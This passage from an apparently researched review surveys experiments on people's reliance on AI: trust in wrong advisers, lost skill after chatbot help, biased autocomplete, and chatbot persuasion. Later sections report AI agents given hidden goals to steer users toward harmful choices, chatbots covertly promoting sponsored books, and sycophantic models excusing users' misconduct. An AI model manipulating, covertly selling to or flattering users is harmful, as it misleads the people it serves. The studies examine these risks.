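A better test is to let people find out that an AI is unreliable and see whether they stop following it. Shaw and Nave designed their third experiment partly for this purpose. Participants who received feedback rejected more wrong answers, but still followed more than half of the wrong answers they saw. However, each person saw only about three planted errors, which gave them little to learn from.

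In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) gave people a clearer record by which to judge an AI adviser. Students answered questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with the adviser, which argued for positions the researchers had chosen. For some students it was right in all of the first four conversations, and for others it was wrong in all four. In the fifth it always disagreed with the student. In the first two experiments, the instructions warned that the adviser might be wrong and told students to think critically. The table gives the percentage of students who adopted the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

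| Last question | Feedback after each conversation | Adviser right four times | Adviser wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Student unsure | Yes | 95 | 61 |
| Student unsure | No | 90 | 89 |
| Student confident and correct | Yes | 67 | 21 |
| Student confident and correct | No | 38 | 48 |

Students who got feedback learned to discount a bad adviser, although not completely. The adviser's record made no reliable difference to students who got no feedback. They rated the bad adviser as wrong somewhat more often than the good one, but they kept accepting its answers, and their trust stayed high throughout. They resisted false claims better in the early conversations, which covered questions they felt sure about, so existing knowledge gave some protection.

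A general warning did little, which suggests that participants did not follow the AI merely because nobody had warned them. Four corrections cut agreement from 67% to 21% among confident students, which suggests that people do not follow an AI regardless of its errors. Both results are consistent with people trusting AI by default and being unable to tell when it is wrong. Jones and colleagues point out that prompt, clear feedback is rare outside the laboratory, where people may not learn for years that advice about a diet or a career was wrong.

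The same research bears on whether people defer to AI more than to other people, which Ganapini and colleagues doubt. In a fourth experiment, AI advisers persuaded students 83% of the time and human advisers 65%. This doesn't settle the question, because the AI and the humans made different arguments, and the AI may have argued better. Arguments clearly mattered, since 42% of confident students adopted the AI's answer after a conversation, compared with 17% of those who saw only a one-line message from "The LLM Assistant" naming the answer. If people accepted whatever an AI told them, the one-line message should have worked nearly as well.

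Shaw and Nave infer "cognitive surrender" from participants' answers. A participant who consults the chatbot and gives its wrong answer counts as surrendering, and one who rejects that answer and gives the correct one counts as offloading. When people consulted a faulty chatbot, 73.2% of cases counted as surrender and 19.7% as offloading. In the rest, people rejected the chatbot's answer but gave another wrong one. The measure treats someone who read the explanation carefully and found it convincing the same as someone who copied the answer without reading the explanation. The experiments establish that people's accuracy depends heavily on the chatbot's, but showing that they stopped thinking would require evidence about what they did before answering.

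Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be rational. Shaw told Dolan (2026), in *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to "cognitive surrender," study finds*, that the issue is calibration, or knowing when AI is helping a person think and when it is doing the thinking. He also suspects that users often surrender without realising it. He and his critics largely agree about calibration, and the experiments support them. They still disagree about whether poor calibration towards AI is a new mental process or ordinary trust in a source that is hard to check.

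### From puzzles to decisions

Nobody seems to have published a direct replication of Shaw and Nave's experiments. Shaw told Dolan that a good replication would need a live chatbot that people can choose whether to consult, and that researchers should control its accuracy only on the question at hand. The newer studies depart from that design. Jones and colleagues did not let people choose whether to get advice, and Marcoccia and colleagues used recorded answers in four of their five experiments. Their results still broadly agree with Shaw and Nave's, which is encouraging because the pattern does not depend on one set of puzzles or one way of delivering advice.

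Shaw called the original experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon" rather than a full picture of how people use AI. Errors should be harder to catch in ordinary life than in puzzles. Anyone can check the price of the ball in a few seconds, but Marta would have to read her contract and perhaps some consumer law to check what her chatbot tells her about the internet bill. But she has more reason to be careful than someone who might lose 10 cents, because she will pay the bill herself. Real assistants also are not designed to give wrong answers half the time.

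Many decisions have no correct answer for an AI to supply. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), participants discussed a charitable donation with an AI adviser or a human one, or received no advice. They rated the AI as more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, although both suggested almost the same amounts on average. But all three groups donated similar amounts. People who readily accept an AI's answer to a factual question may be much less willing to let it decide what to do with their money.

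## Experiments on performance after the assistant is taken away

Researchers test how an AI assistant affects people's own abilities by letting some participants work with one, taking it away, and then giving everyone the same test. In several trials, people who had used AI did worse on the test than people who had worked without it, but in one closely supervised trial the AI users did better.

### Fractions and reading after ten minutes with a chatbot

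*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 1,222 people. In the first, 354 adults worked through 15 fraction problems, which began with sums like 3/5 + 1/4 and became harder. A randomly chosen group could use a GPT-5 chatbot for the first 12 problems. The chatbot already had the solutions, so a participant could type "answer?" and copy the reply. Everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and their pay did not depend on how many they solved.

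People who had the chatbot until the last three problems solved 57% of those problems and skipped 20%, while the control group, which never had it, solved 74% and skipped 11%. Liu and colleagues treat skipping as a sign of low persistence, since there was no penalty for a wrong guess.

The two groups were no longer comparable by then. Liu and colleagues had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, to remove people who could not do basic fractions, but people with a chatbot could reach three by copying its answers. This rule and an attention check removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group and only 6 of the 191 with a chatbot. The control group had lost its weakest members, so it would have scored higher on the test even if the chatbot had no effect. This could account for the whole gap. If the excluded people had all stayed in and solved none of the test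 problems, the averages would have been about 55% with the chatbot and 54% without. That assumption is extreme, but the possibility that exclusions explain the gap means the first experiment proves little by itself.

Liu and colleagues recognised the problem and fixed it in a second experiment with 667 people. Everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers excluded only those who solved none of them or failed the attention check. This removed 12% of the chatbot group and 13% of the control group. The control group also got a side panel, which showed worked examples they had already seen and disappeared before the test.

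The gap shrank to six points, with the chatbot group solving 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%. If the chatbot made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 2 times in 100. The chatbot group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. Among people who had solved all three easy problems at the start, the gap in solved problems was about as large, with 78% solved in the chatbot group and 85% in the control group.

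Two details of the design may have widened the six-point gap. The instructions encouraged the control group to use pen and paper and take their time, but didn't give the chatbot group this advice. One of the three test problems was also repeated from the practice set, where people in the control group had already tried to solve it themselves. Neither detail would matter much if the gap were large, but they could matter for a gap of this size.

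The third experiment used reading questions from practice material for the SAT, an American college admissions test. 168 people answered five questions, either with or without a chatbot, and then three more alone. On those three, people who had used the chatbot got 76% right and the others got 89%. The chatbot users skipped 8% of the questions and the others skipped 1%, counting any answer given in under five seconds as a skip.

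### Missed practice or lost patience

Ten minutes is too short a time to forget how to divide fractions, so these results cannot be deskilling in the usual sense. The control group may have improved by practising while the chatbot group did not. People who had just received instant answers may also have been less willing to make an effort.

The reading experiment suggests that a difference in effort explains the gap, because five practice questions can hardly make an adult a better reader. Skipping in the fraction experiments also suggests this, because skipped problems counted as unsolved and account for about half of the gap in solved problems. But people also skip problems they find too hard, so skipping is not a pure measure of motivation.

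Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons why people might give up sooner. People who have watched a chatbot solve problems in seconds may feel that several minutes is too long to spend on one. They also have less chance to discover what they can do alone, so they may underestimate themselves. The experiments did not measure either process. A simpler explanation is that people were annoyed at losing the chatbot. The researchers tried to rule this out by also taking away the control group's side panel, but losing a few familiar examples is less disappointing than losing a chatbot that can solve the problems.

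Paying participants a bonus for correct answers would help to separate these explanations, since they had no financial reason to struggle with a problem they could skip. If the bonus closed the gap, the chatbot would have changed how hard people try when there is no bonus, but not what they are able to do. Gilbert drew this distinction between incentive and capacity.

### A supervised trial in which AI helped

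Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, found the opposite at Middlebury College in the United States. They gave 211 students up to 35 minutes to learn about an unfamiliar topic, such as carbon capture or gene editing, and write an essay of about 500 words on it. They randomly chose which rooms allowed AI. Students in those rooms had a ChatGPT account open on their screens, and about 70% used it. Supervisors watched all the rooms. Correct answers and good essays earned tickets in a lottery with $100 prizes.

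Everyone then took a short test without AI. Students from the rooms without AI got 56.3% right, and earlier access to AI added 7.2 percentage points. On an unannounced test a week later, students from the rooms without AI got 50.0% right, and earlier access added 3.9 points. If AI had no lasting effect, a gain that large would appear by chance about 7 times in 100, so the evidence for a lasting gain is weaker than the evidence for an immediate one. On the day of the second test, the students who had been allowed AI also wrote somewhat better essays without it, though that result is similarly uncertain.

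Cheating may have inflated the first result. Students with access to AI cheated more often on the first test, and Contractor and Reyes estimate that the cheating produced about a fifth of the immediate gain. Excluding everyone who admitted cheating reduced the gain from 0.28 to 0.15 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores spread). Nobody cheated in the second session, and the gain there was 0.21.

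Students who had AI spent a smaller share of their time writing and a larger share reading and searching, which may be why it helped. In Contractor and Reyes's model, a chatbot that explains things makes each minute of reading more productive, while one that writes the essay removes a reason to study. The first effect was larger on average in this trial.

The fixed session also kept students from stopping early, and both groups spent about 33 minutes on the task. At home, a student can stop once a chatbot has finished the homework. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary students by Strömberg and colleagues, in which the students who lost most from AI were those who finished their homework fastest. AI users did as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework. Contractor and Reyes therefore do not claim that widespread use of AI will raise learning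 overall.

### Asking for answers and asking for hints

The most obvious explanation for these differing findings is that a chatbot harms people who use it for answers and helps people who use it as a tutor. Liu and colleagues' second experiment appears to support this. At the end, they asked people in the chatbot group how they had mainly used it.

| Use of the chatbot | Share of chatbot group | Test problems solved | Test problems skipped |
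|---|---|---|---|
| To get answers | 61% | 65% | 13% |
| To get hints or clarifications | 27% | 76% | 5% |
| Not used | 12% | 89% | 7% |
| Control group, no chatbot | – | 77% | 7% |

People who asked for hints did about as well as the control group, and people who asked for answers did worse. But participants chose how to use the chatbot, so these groups may have differed from the start. People who ignored the chatbot solved 89% of the test problems, 12 percentage points more than people who never had one. An unused chatbot cannot have taught them anything, so they were probably better at fractions or more determined, even though the easy problems at the start showed no significant difference. Similarly, someone who wants to collect the fee and leave will ask for answers and later skip hard problems, even if the chatbot has no effect on her. Liu and colleagues caution that these findings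 are not necessarily causal.

Contractor and Reyes face the same difficulty, because their students also chose how to use AI. Chat logs showed that 61% of the students who used AI worked with it, mostly by asking for explanations, while 9% had it do the work and 27% did both. Students who worked with it kept most of their advantage on the test a week later. Those who had it do the work submitted essays 1.5 standard deviations better than the control group's in the first session, but wrote slightly worse ones when they had to work alone. This pattern fits the theory well, but 9% of the AI users is fewer than ten students.

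*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a trial in which 52 programmers completed two tasks with Trio, a library of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half had a chatbot that could write the entire solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The chatbot group averaged about 50% and the others about 67%, with the widest gap on questions about finding errors in code. During the tasks, the median person without the chatbot ran into three errors, compared with one in the chatbot group, and had to fix them alone. Shen and Tamkin think people learned by fixing these errors. The chatbot did not make people significantly faster on average, though everyone who had it finished both tasks and four of the 26 people without it did not.

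Shen and Tamkin then watched the screen recordings and sorted the chatbot users by behaviour. Twelve people relied on the chatbot to write or repair their code, and each of their subgroups averaged below 40% on the quiz. Another twelve asked for explanations or about concepts, and their subgroups averaged 65% or more, roughly the level of people without AI. The best scores, averaging 86%, came from only two people, who had the chatbot write the code and then questioned it until they understood. The randomized comparison supports the claim that access to the chatbot reduced learning, but the later sorting cannot show that asking better questions would have prevented that loss.

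### Giving people different kinds of help at random

The solution is for researchers to decide what help people get. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) did this in the field experiment with nearly 1,000 high-school students described earlier, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. According to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*, it took place in Turkey in autumn 2023, in about fifty classrooms, over four 90-minute mathematics sessions. One group practised with a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, another used a version that drew on teachers' input and gave hints instead of solutions, and a third had no AI.

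KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that students with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than students without AI, then scored 17% lower on the exam. Compared with students without AI, those with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and scored about the same on the exam. In an earlier version of the paper, *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (2024), Bastani and colleagues suggest that students used the ordinary chatbot as a "crutch".

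Because students did not choose their version, the difference in results between the two chatbots is good evidence that the kind of help matters. It does not show that hints alone made the difference, since the better version also contained material from teachers. That version avoided harm, but students who more than doubled their practice scores with it learned no more, judging by the exam, than students who worked without AI.

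Contractor and Reyes collected six experiments, including this one, that steered learners towards different uses of the same AI tool. In four of them, steering learners to do more of the thinking raised later test scores, by a modest 0.13 to 0.22 standard deviations in three experiments and by 0.78 in the other. In the fifth, students whose tutor guided them step by step gained no more knowledge than students using ordinary ChatGPT. In the sixth, written guidance persuaded students to paste fewer questions into the chatbot but did not raise their exam scores.

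Less help is not always better, either. Wu, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI Usage and Informativeness on Skill Development*, had 132 people put six objects in order by reasoning from clues. For 20 minutes, one group could ask a simulated AI for the position of one object in each puzzle, another group could ask for the positions of three, and the rest had no AI. People earned one point for each solved puzzle and lost a fifth of a point for each request. In a final round without AI, the group that had been offered three positions did about as well as people who never had AI. The group that had been offered only one did worse, though the difference was uncertain (it would arise by chance about 8 times in 100).

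Neither version of the help explained anything. The single position should have been the safer kind if small hints protect learning, but it interrupted people's reasoning and sometimes gave them information they already knew from the clues. A good hint in mathematics, by contrast, gives the learner a reason or a next step that she can use again on another problem.

Wu and colleagues also report that heavy users of the AI did worse afterwards than people with similar starting scores who never used it. The heavy users placed an average of 4.15 of the six objects correctly, compared with 4.99, and took 116 seconds per puzzle instead of 78. Matching on starting scores makes the comparison fairer, but it cannot remove differences in motivation. Some people in the comparison group could have used the AI but chose not to, which may be a sign of determination.

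### Brain activity during essay writing

In the best-known study in this area, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (2025), Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology asked 54 people to write essays with ChatGPT, with a search engine or with neither. They recorded participants' brain activity using electroencephalography (EEG), which measures electrical activity at the scalp. They then calculated connectivity, a measure of how closely the signals from different places on the scalp vary together.

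According to the summary in *PAUSE* (2026), ChatGPT users had the weakest brain connectivity, felt the least ownership of their essays and had trouble recalling what they wrote. In a final session, some of them wrote without ChatGPT and still seemed less engaged. Kosmyna and colleagues called this "cognitive debt", by analogy with borrowing, because a person who saves effort now may have difficulties later.

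Weaker connectivity during the ChatGPT sessions is unsurprising, because a person who composes fewer sentences has less to plan and remember. It does not mean that ChatGPT damaged anyone's brain or reduced anyone's skill. The poor recall is more informative, since people remember little of a text they did not compose. However, it concerns memory of one essay, not the ability to write.

Only the final session could show a debt, and *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* (2026) notes that just 18 participants remained by then. The researchers had also swapped the conditions, so only about half of those 18 had previously used ChatGPT. With so few people, one or two unusual recordings can change an average. Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, criticise the small sample and also raise concerns about the EEG analysis, its reproducibility,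 and inconsistent reporting of the results. The larger trials without EEG are better evidence about what people can do unaided.

### Why the trials disagree

| Trial | Task | Help available | Unaided test | Result after AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, second experiment | Fractions | Chatbot with the solutions | Immediately | 71%, against 77% without AI |
| Liu and colleagues, third experiment | Reading questions | Chatbot | Immediately | 76%, against 89% |
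| Shen and Tamkin | New programming library | Chatbot able to write all the code | Immediately | About 50%, against 67% |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | Ordinary chatbot | Same session | 17% lower |
| Bastani and colleagues | School mathematics | Chatbot giving hints | Same session | About equal |
| Wu and colleagues | Logic puzzles | One position per puzzle | Immediately | Worse, but uncertain |
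| Wu and colleagues | Logic puzzles | Three positions per puzzle | Immediately | About equal |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | Any AI tool | Immediately | 7.2 points higher |
| Contractor and Reyes | New topic and essay | Any AI tool | One week later | 3.9 points higher, but uncertain |

The positive result is in line with other research. Contractor and Reyes compared their trial with 14 other studies of AI and learning and found an average gain of 0.19 standard deviations, although many of those studies used specially designed tutors rather than the chatbots most people have.

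The difference in tasks probably explains much of the difference in results. On the fraction problems, the chatbot did exactly what the test later required, so people missed relevant practice each time they copied an answer. The Middlebury test measured what students knew about a topic. Students can still learn about carbon capture from a chatbot's explanation, and those who have it write their essay may still read about the subject. Marta could likewise learn from a chatbot when a provider may raise its prices, and use that knowledge on her next bill. A finished letter is less useful to her if she wants to become good at writing complaints.

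Incentives differed too. Liu and colleagues paid a fixed sum, and so did Shen and Tamkin, who also told participants to finish as fast as possible. Under those conditions, it makes sense to copy the answer and move on. The Middlebury students knew they would be tested and could win money by learning the material. But a reward for correct answers does not ensure that AI helps, because Wu and colleagues offered one, charged for help, and still found no average benefit from AI.

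Of these explanations, the kind of help has the best experimental support, because trials have assigned it at random. It also interacts with the task and the incentives. People with no reason to learn tend to copy from a chatbot that has been given the solutions. When people have a reason to learn and the subject is unfamiliar, more of them will ask for explanations, as most AI users at Middlebury did.

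A test given right after the assistant is taken away could exaggerate either the harm or the benefit. Annoyance and lowered patience might fade by the next day, whereas the effects of missed practice would still show. A gain in knowledge may also shrink as people forget, as seems to have happened at Middlebury.

These explanations are hard to separate because the trials differ in all these ways at once. An experiment could repeat the fraction problems and independently vary whether people earn money for correct test answers and whether they take the test immediately or a week later. If the harm disappeared with pay or delay, effort would mostly explain it. If the harm remained in every version, people would have missed something they needed to learn.

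### Results after more than a week

Most of these trials kept both the period of AI use and the delay before the unaided test short. Liu and colleagues, Shen and Tamkin, and Wu and colleagues all finished within a single session. Contractor and Reyes waited a week before the unaided test, but their students had used AI for at most 35 minutes. The essay study ran over four months, longer than the others, but its final comparison included only a handful of people.

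Riva and colleagues describe a longer, three-month trial with 133 patent lawyers. AI improved the drafts of junior lawyers more than those of senior ones. On a later task without AI, however, the gains were concentrated among the senior lawyers, and the juniors showed none on average. The senior lawyers may have known enough to learn from the AI's drafts. The result suggests that better work with AI should not be taken as a sign that a beginner is learning, but it is not evidence that AI made the juniors worse.

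Evidence from customer support is more hopeful. According to Riva and colleagues, workers kept part of their productivity gains when the AI system went down, which suggests that they had learned something from its suggestions. The outages were a natural test in an ordinary workplace.

There is also some evidence of lasting harm. Liu and colleagues cite a trial by Barcaui (2025), in which undergraduates who used AI for coursework had a lasting drop in performance. *PAUSE* summarises an analysis of 3.2 million interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After the release of ChatGPT, students spent much less time on the kinds of problem that AI could solve, and they did worse on later supervised questions testing what they remembered. The analysis covers far more students and a far longer period than any of the trials, but it is not an experiment. The colonoscopy study mentioned earlier,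 in which experienced doctors found fewer growths without AI after they began using it routinely, is not an experiment either. No trial has yet followed people through years of everyday use and then tested them without the assistant.

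## Experiments on users' opinions and choices

Researchers can't mark a view on the death penalty or a choice of novel as right or wrong, as they can an answer on a mathematics test. To study opinions and choices, they therefore make an assistant favour one side and measure how far its users move towards that side. They compare these users with people who had a more neutral assistant or none.

### Autocomplete that takes sides

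Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested a writing assistant that suggests longer passages than ordinary autocomplete and favours one side of a debate. *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (2026) reports their two experiments with 2,582 people.

In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote a short essay about standardized testing in schools. Some wrote without help. Others could press the tab key to accept suggestions from the language model GPT-3.5, which were about 24 words long and always favoured testing. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments, then wrote without suggestions. Afterwards, everyone answered a survey that mixed the question about testing with unrelated ones so that people would not guess the study's purpose (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics*).

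Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* gives an example from the second experiment. When a participant writing about whether the death penalty should be illegal typed "In my view", the assistant suggested text saying the death penalty should be illegal because it violates the constitutional ban on cruel and unusual punishment.

On a scale from 1 to 5, people who wrote with the biased suggestions ended up nearly half a point closer to the AI's position than people who wrote alone. A shift of that size could matter on an issue that divides people almost evenly, though it would not turn a firm opponent into a supporter. The list of arguments had a weaker effect than the suggestions.

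In the second experiment, the researchers asked 1,097 people for their opinions weeks before each person wrote about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The suggestions, now from GPT-4, leaned liberal on some topics and conservative on others. People who saw them moved from their earlier positions towards the AI's, while people who wrote alone did not.

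Few participants noticed the bias. About three-quarters called the suggestions "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News, and most completely rejected the idea that the assistant had influenced them. In the second experiment, the researchers warned some people about the bias before they wrote and told others immediately afterwards. Neither group's opinions shifted any less. Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". People who are warned learn that the suggestions are slanted but not what they would have written without them, so they may not know what to correct. Naaman now writes down his own thoughts before he asks an AI for help.

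### Why writing might change the writer's mind

The researchers' explanation is that people come to hold the views they have written down. Psychologists have several accounts of how this could happen. A writer who notices a gap between her essay and her opinion may change the opinion to relieve the discomfort, known as cognitive dissonance. According to self-perception theory, she works out what she thinks partly by looking at what she has done, much as she would work out what another person thinks. Or writing the essay may have made one side's arguments easier to recall when she answers the survey, an effect called biased scanning.

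In an earlier experiment, *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write a post about whether social media is good for society. An opinionated assistant changed what they argued, as rated by independent judges, and the opinions they gave in a later survey. *Reactive Writers* (2026) examined 1,290 writing sessions with similar assistants. The assistant that was positive about social media mostly proposed topics such as global connections and news, while the critical one proposed addiction and bullying. The topics people wrote about shifted accordingly, so an assistant can influence an essay's subject as well as its wording.

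The comparison with the list of arguments is the main evidence that writing matters, but repetition or timing might instead explain the suggestions' stronger effect. People read the list once, while the suggestions kept appearing as they typed, just when they were looking for something to say. The preprint attributes the influence partly to people putting biased views into their own writing. The version published in *Science Advances* is more cautious and says only that easier access to the biased information does not fully explain the effect.

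Opinions also shifted among the roughly 30% of participants who accepted no suggestions. The explanation could still be right, because those people may have written about the suggested topics in their own words. They also chose not to accept anything, so they may have differed from the control group in other ways. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that the experiments were not designed to identify the mechanism. One test of the explanation would be to show people the same suggestions, at the same pace, beside an essay that somebody else is writing. If their opinions shifted just as much, people would not need to write the essay themselves for the effect to occur.

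### Chatbots that argue for a policy

A chatbot can also try to persuade people openly. In the largest study of this, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 language models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a policy statement from 0 to 100, discussed it for about nine minutes with a chatbot instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again.

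On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points compared with a control group that had no persuasive conversation. People who disagreed at the start moved by 15.2 points. Talking to GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a 200-word message it had written.

Giving the models information about the participant, so that they could tailor their arguments, added less than half a point to the effect in these experiments, though many people worry about this kind of persuasion. Telling the models to supply facts and evidence raised the average effect from 8.3 points with a basic instruction to 10.6, but it also made some of them less accurate. An automated check, which professional fact-checkers helped to validate, rated 62% of the claims from the most persuasive version of GPT-4o as accurate when it had this instruction and 78% when it had a different one.

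The persuasion does not seem to have come from the false claims. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it made more false claims but was no more convincing. More likely, a model that produces many claims quickly also gets more of them wrong.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with human persuaders, including world-champion debaters. The debaters helped to choose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them by 4.6 points more. When the researchers made the AI write as briefly and slowly as the debaters, its factual claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and it no longer had an advantage over debaters who had since received extra coaching. AI's advantage therefore seems to come largely from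 how much information it can deliver.

Participants could see that the chatbot was arguing with them, but they were poor judges of whether it was telling the truth. How strongly they suspected a persuader of lying or making things up was almost unrelated to the share of its claims that were false.

AI also influenced charitable donations. Participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to an AI or a professional fundraiser. Compared with people who had chatted about something else, those who talked to the AI gave 21 pence more and those who talked to a fundraiser gave 7 pence more. In the donation experiment described earlier, an AI's advice made no difference to how much people gave. The results may differ because the AI in the fundraising experiment was instructed to raise money.

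### Agents with a hidden goal

People have less reason to be on guard when a persuader hides its aim. *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 233 people who made either financial or emotional decisions in hypothetical situations. Each situation had one good option and three harmful ones. For someone buying a fitness tracker, the harmful options were a suspiciously cheap product that might not exist, a model well over budget, and one with a low price but a costly subscription. For someone who had quarrelled with a close friend, they were withdrawing, venting and blaming oneself.

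Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten messages with an agent built on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. One agent had instructions to help. Another had a secret scoring system that gave it 100 points for steering the person to a particular harmful option and no points if the person chose the good one. A third had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychology.

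In the emotional situations, about 42% of people switched to a harmful option after talking to either of the manipulative agents, compared with 13% after talking to the helpful one. In the financial situations, the rate was about 60% with the manipulative agents. The paper gives the helpful agent's rate as 28% in one place and 36% in another. The 28% figure fits the paper's overall averages better, but the difference is large with either figure.

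The list of tactics hardly changed how many people switched, and Sabour and colleagues take this to mean that a hidden goal is enough to sway people. But even the agent without the list was given each participant's personality scores and told to reason about the person's beliefs and emotions. That makes it more elaborate than a shopping assistant with one line about preferred products added to its instructions.

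More than three-quarters of participants in each manipulated group still found the agent helpful. The researchers did not ask directly whether the agent had ulterior motives, but some participants mentioned signs of them. In the financial situations, 13% did so after talking to the manipulative agent without the tactics, and 29% after talking to the one with them. In the emotional situations, fewer than 10% did so for either agent. The tactics may therefore have made the agent's manipulation easier to detect without making it more effective.

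The products were unbranded and existed only in the experiment, so participants could not look up reviews. Participants also had none of their own money at stake. The results show that an agent can mislead people when it is almost their only source of information. They are weaker evidence of how often that would happen when Marta chooses a real internet provider.

### A bookshop with sponsored titles

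*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports an experiment with a more realistic choice. 2,012 American eBook readers each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495 real titles, believing they would receive the one they picked. The researchers randomly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored, so someone unaffected by the promotion would choose a sponsored book about 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how accurately people named the promoted books on average, counting those who noticed no bias as zero.

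| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search engine, sponsored books listed first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books listed first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with labels and a warning | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

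Replacing the search engine with a chatbot had little effect on how often people chose sponsored books unless the chatbot was instructed to sell. With that instruction, all five language models in the study had similar effects. Adding a "Sponsored" label and a warning lowered the share of people choosing sponsored books by less than six percentage points, a drop that could be due to chance. This comparison is also less reliable than the others because the labelled and unlabelled groups took part a few weeks apart.

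The chatbots nearly always praised the sponsored books, but their success in promoting them correlated more strongly with how they described the alternatives, which got short, flat descriptions with added reservations. The label may have helped so little because it doesn't mark the books that the chatbot is describing unfavorably, only the one it is promoting.

Salvi and colleagues also tested whether people stood by their choices. Participants could exchange the book for $1, and about a third of each group kept it, with no reliable difference between groups. When participants learned which books were sponsored, the share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in the groups that had faced persuasion. The researchers conclude that the chatbots had created genuine conviction. But about two-thirds of all participants preferred a dollar to a book that cost around $7, so most cannot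 have cared much which one they picked. People are probably easier to steer when they have no strong preference. The sponsored books were also picked at random from titles that matched the reader's request, so a reader who took one lost little. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (2026) accordingly describes the result more narrowly, as the absence of a significant decline on one measure.

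Google extended advertisements to the AI summaries in its desktop search in May 2025, and OpenAI began testing advertisements in ChatGPT in January 2026, according to *Just Ask for a Table* (2026). An advertisement displayed near an answer resembles the experiment's search engine more than its chatbot told to persuade. The chatbot's larger effects would become relevant if a company let payments from sellers shape the answer itself, as some buyers may fear with Meta's planned fee on sales through Muse. *Just Ask for a Table* also tested a defence on twelve language models and found that a short request for a comparison table could counter sponsored recommendations. A table might help by making the chatbot treat every product the same way.

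### Advice that takes the user's side

Sycophancy can mislead users even when no advertiser or campaign is behind it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, began by measuring how common sycophancy is. They used 2,000 posts from an online forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and chose only cases in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. On average, 11 AI models told posters they were not at fault in 51% of these cases.

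The Decoder quotes an example in which someone hung their rubbish on a tree because the park had no bins. The most popular human reply explained that visitors were supposed to take their rubbish home. GPT-4o's reply praised the person's intention to clean up and called the lack of bins regrettable. Fortune (2026) reports that all 11 models were sycophantic to some degree.

Cheng and colleagues then ran two experiments on how such advice affects people. In one, 804 participants read about a conflict, imagined themselves as the person at fault, and saw a reply that either supported or criticised that person. In the other, 800 participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with an AI for eight rounds.

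| Change with sycophantic AI, on a scale from 1 to 7 | Imagined conflict | Own conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in being right | +2.04 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts, perhaps because they knew more about what had happened and already had an opinion. The sycophantic AI was less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which may be one reason its users felt less need to apologise. The journal version, *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026), reports three experiments with 2,405 people and the same overall result.

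The figures in the table compare sycophantic AI with one that did not take the user's side, rather than with no AI. Some of the difference may be because the second AI made people more self-critical. The experiments also recorded only what people intended to do, not whether they later apologised.

People rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, trusted the AI more and were more willing to use it again. A developer that trains its models on users' ratings could therefore unintentionally make the models more sycophantic. Mitchell and colleagues describe a similar feedback loop, in which a developer rewards whatever tired supervisors approve.

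But people sometimes prefer disagreement. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) offered 121 people three AI advisers for everyday dilemmas, such as whether to accept a promotion that would leave less time for the children. The researchers used a questionnaire to work out which decision each person's values favoured. Participants most often (40% of the time) chose to consult the adviser that appealed to their values but recommended the opposite decision. They may have wanted to hear the best case against their own inclination. The dilemmas were other people's, though, and people can welcome disagreement more easily when they have not already behaved badly. The preference also weakened when participants considered using the advisers for new tasks, including some in which the adviser would act for them.

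### How long the effects last

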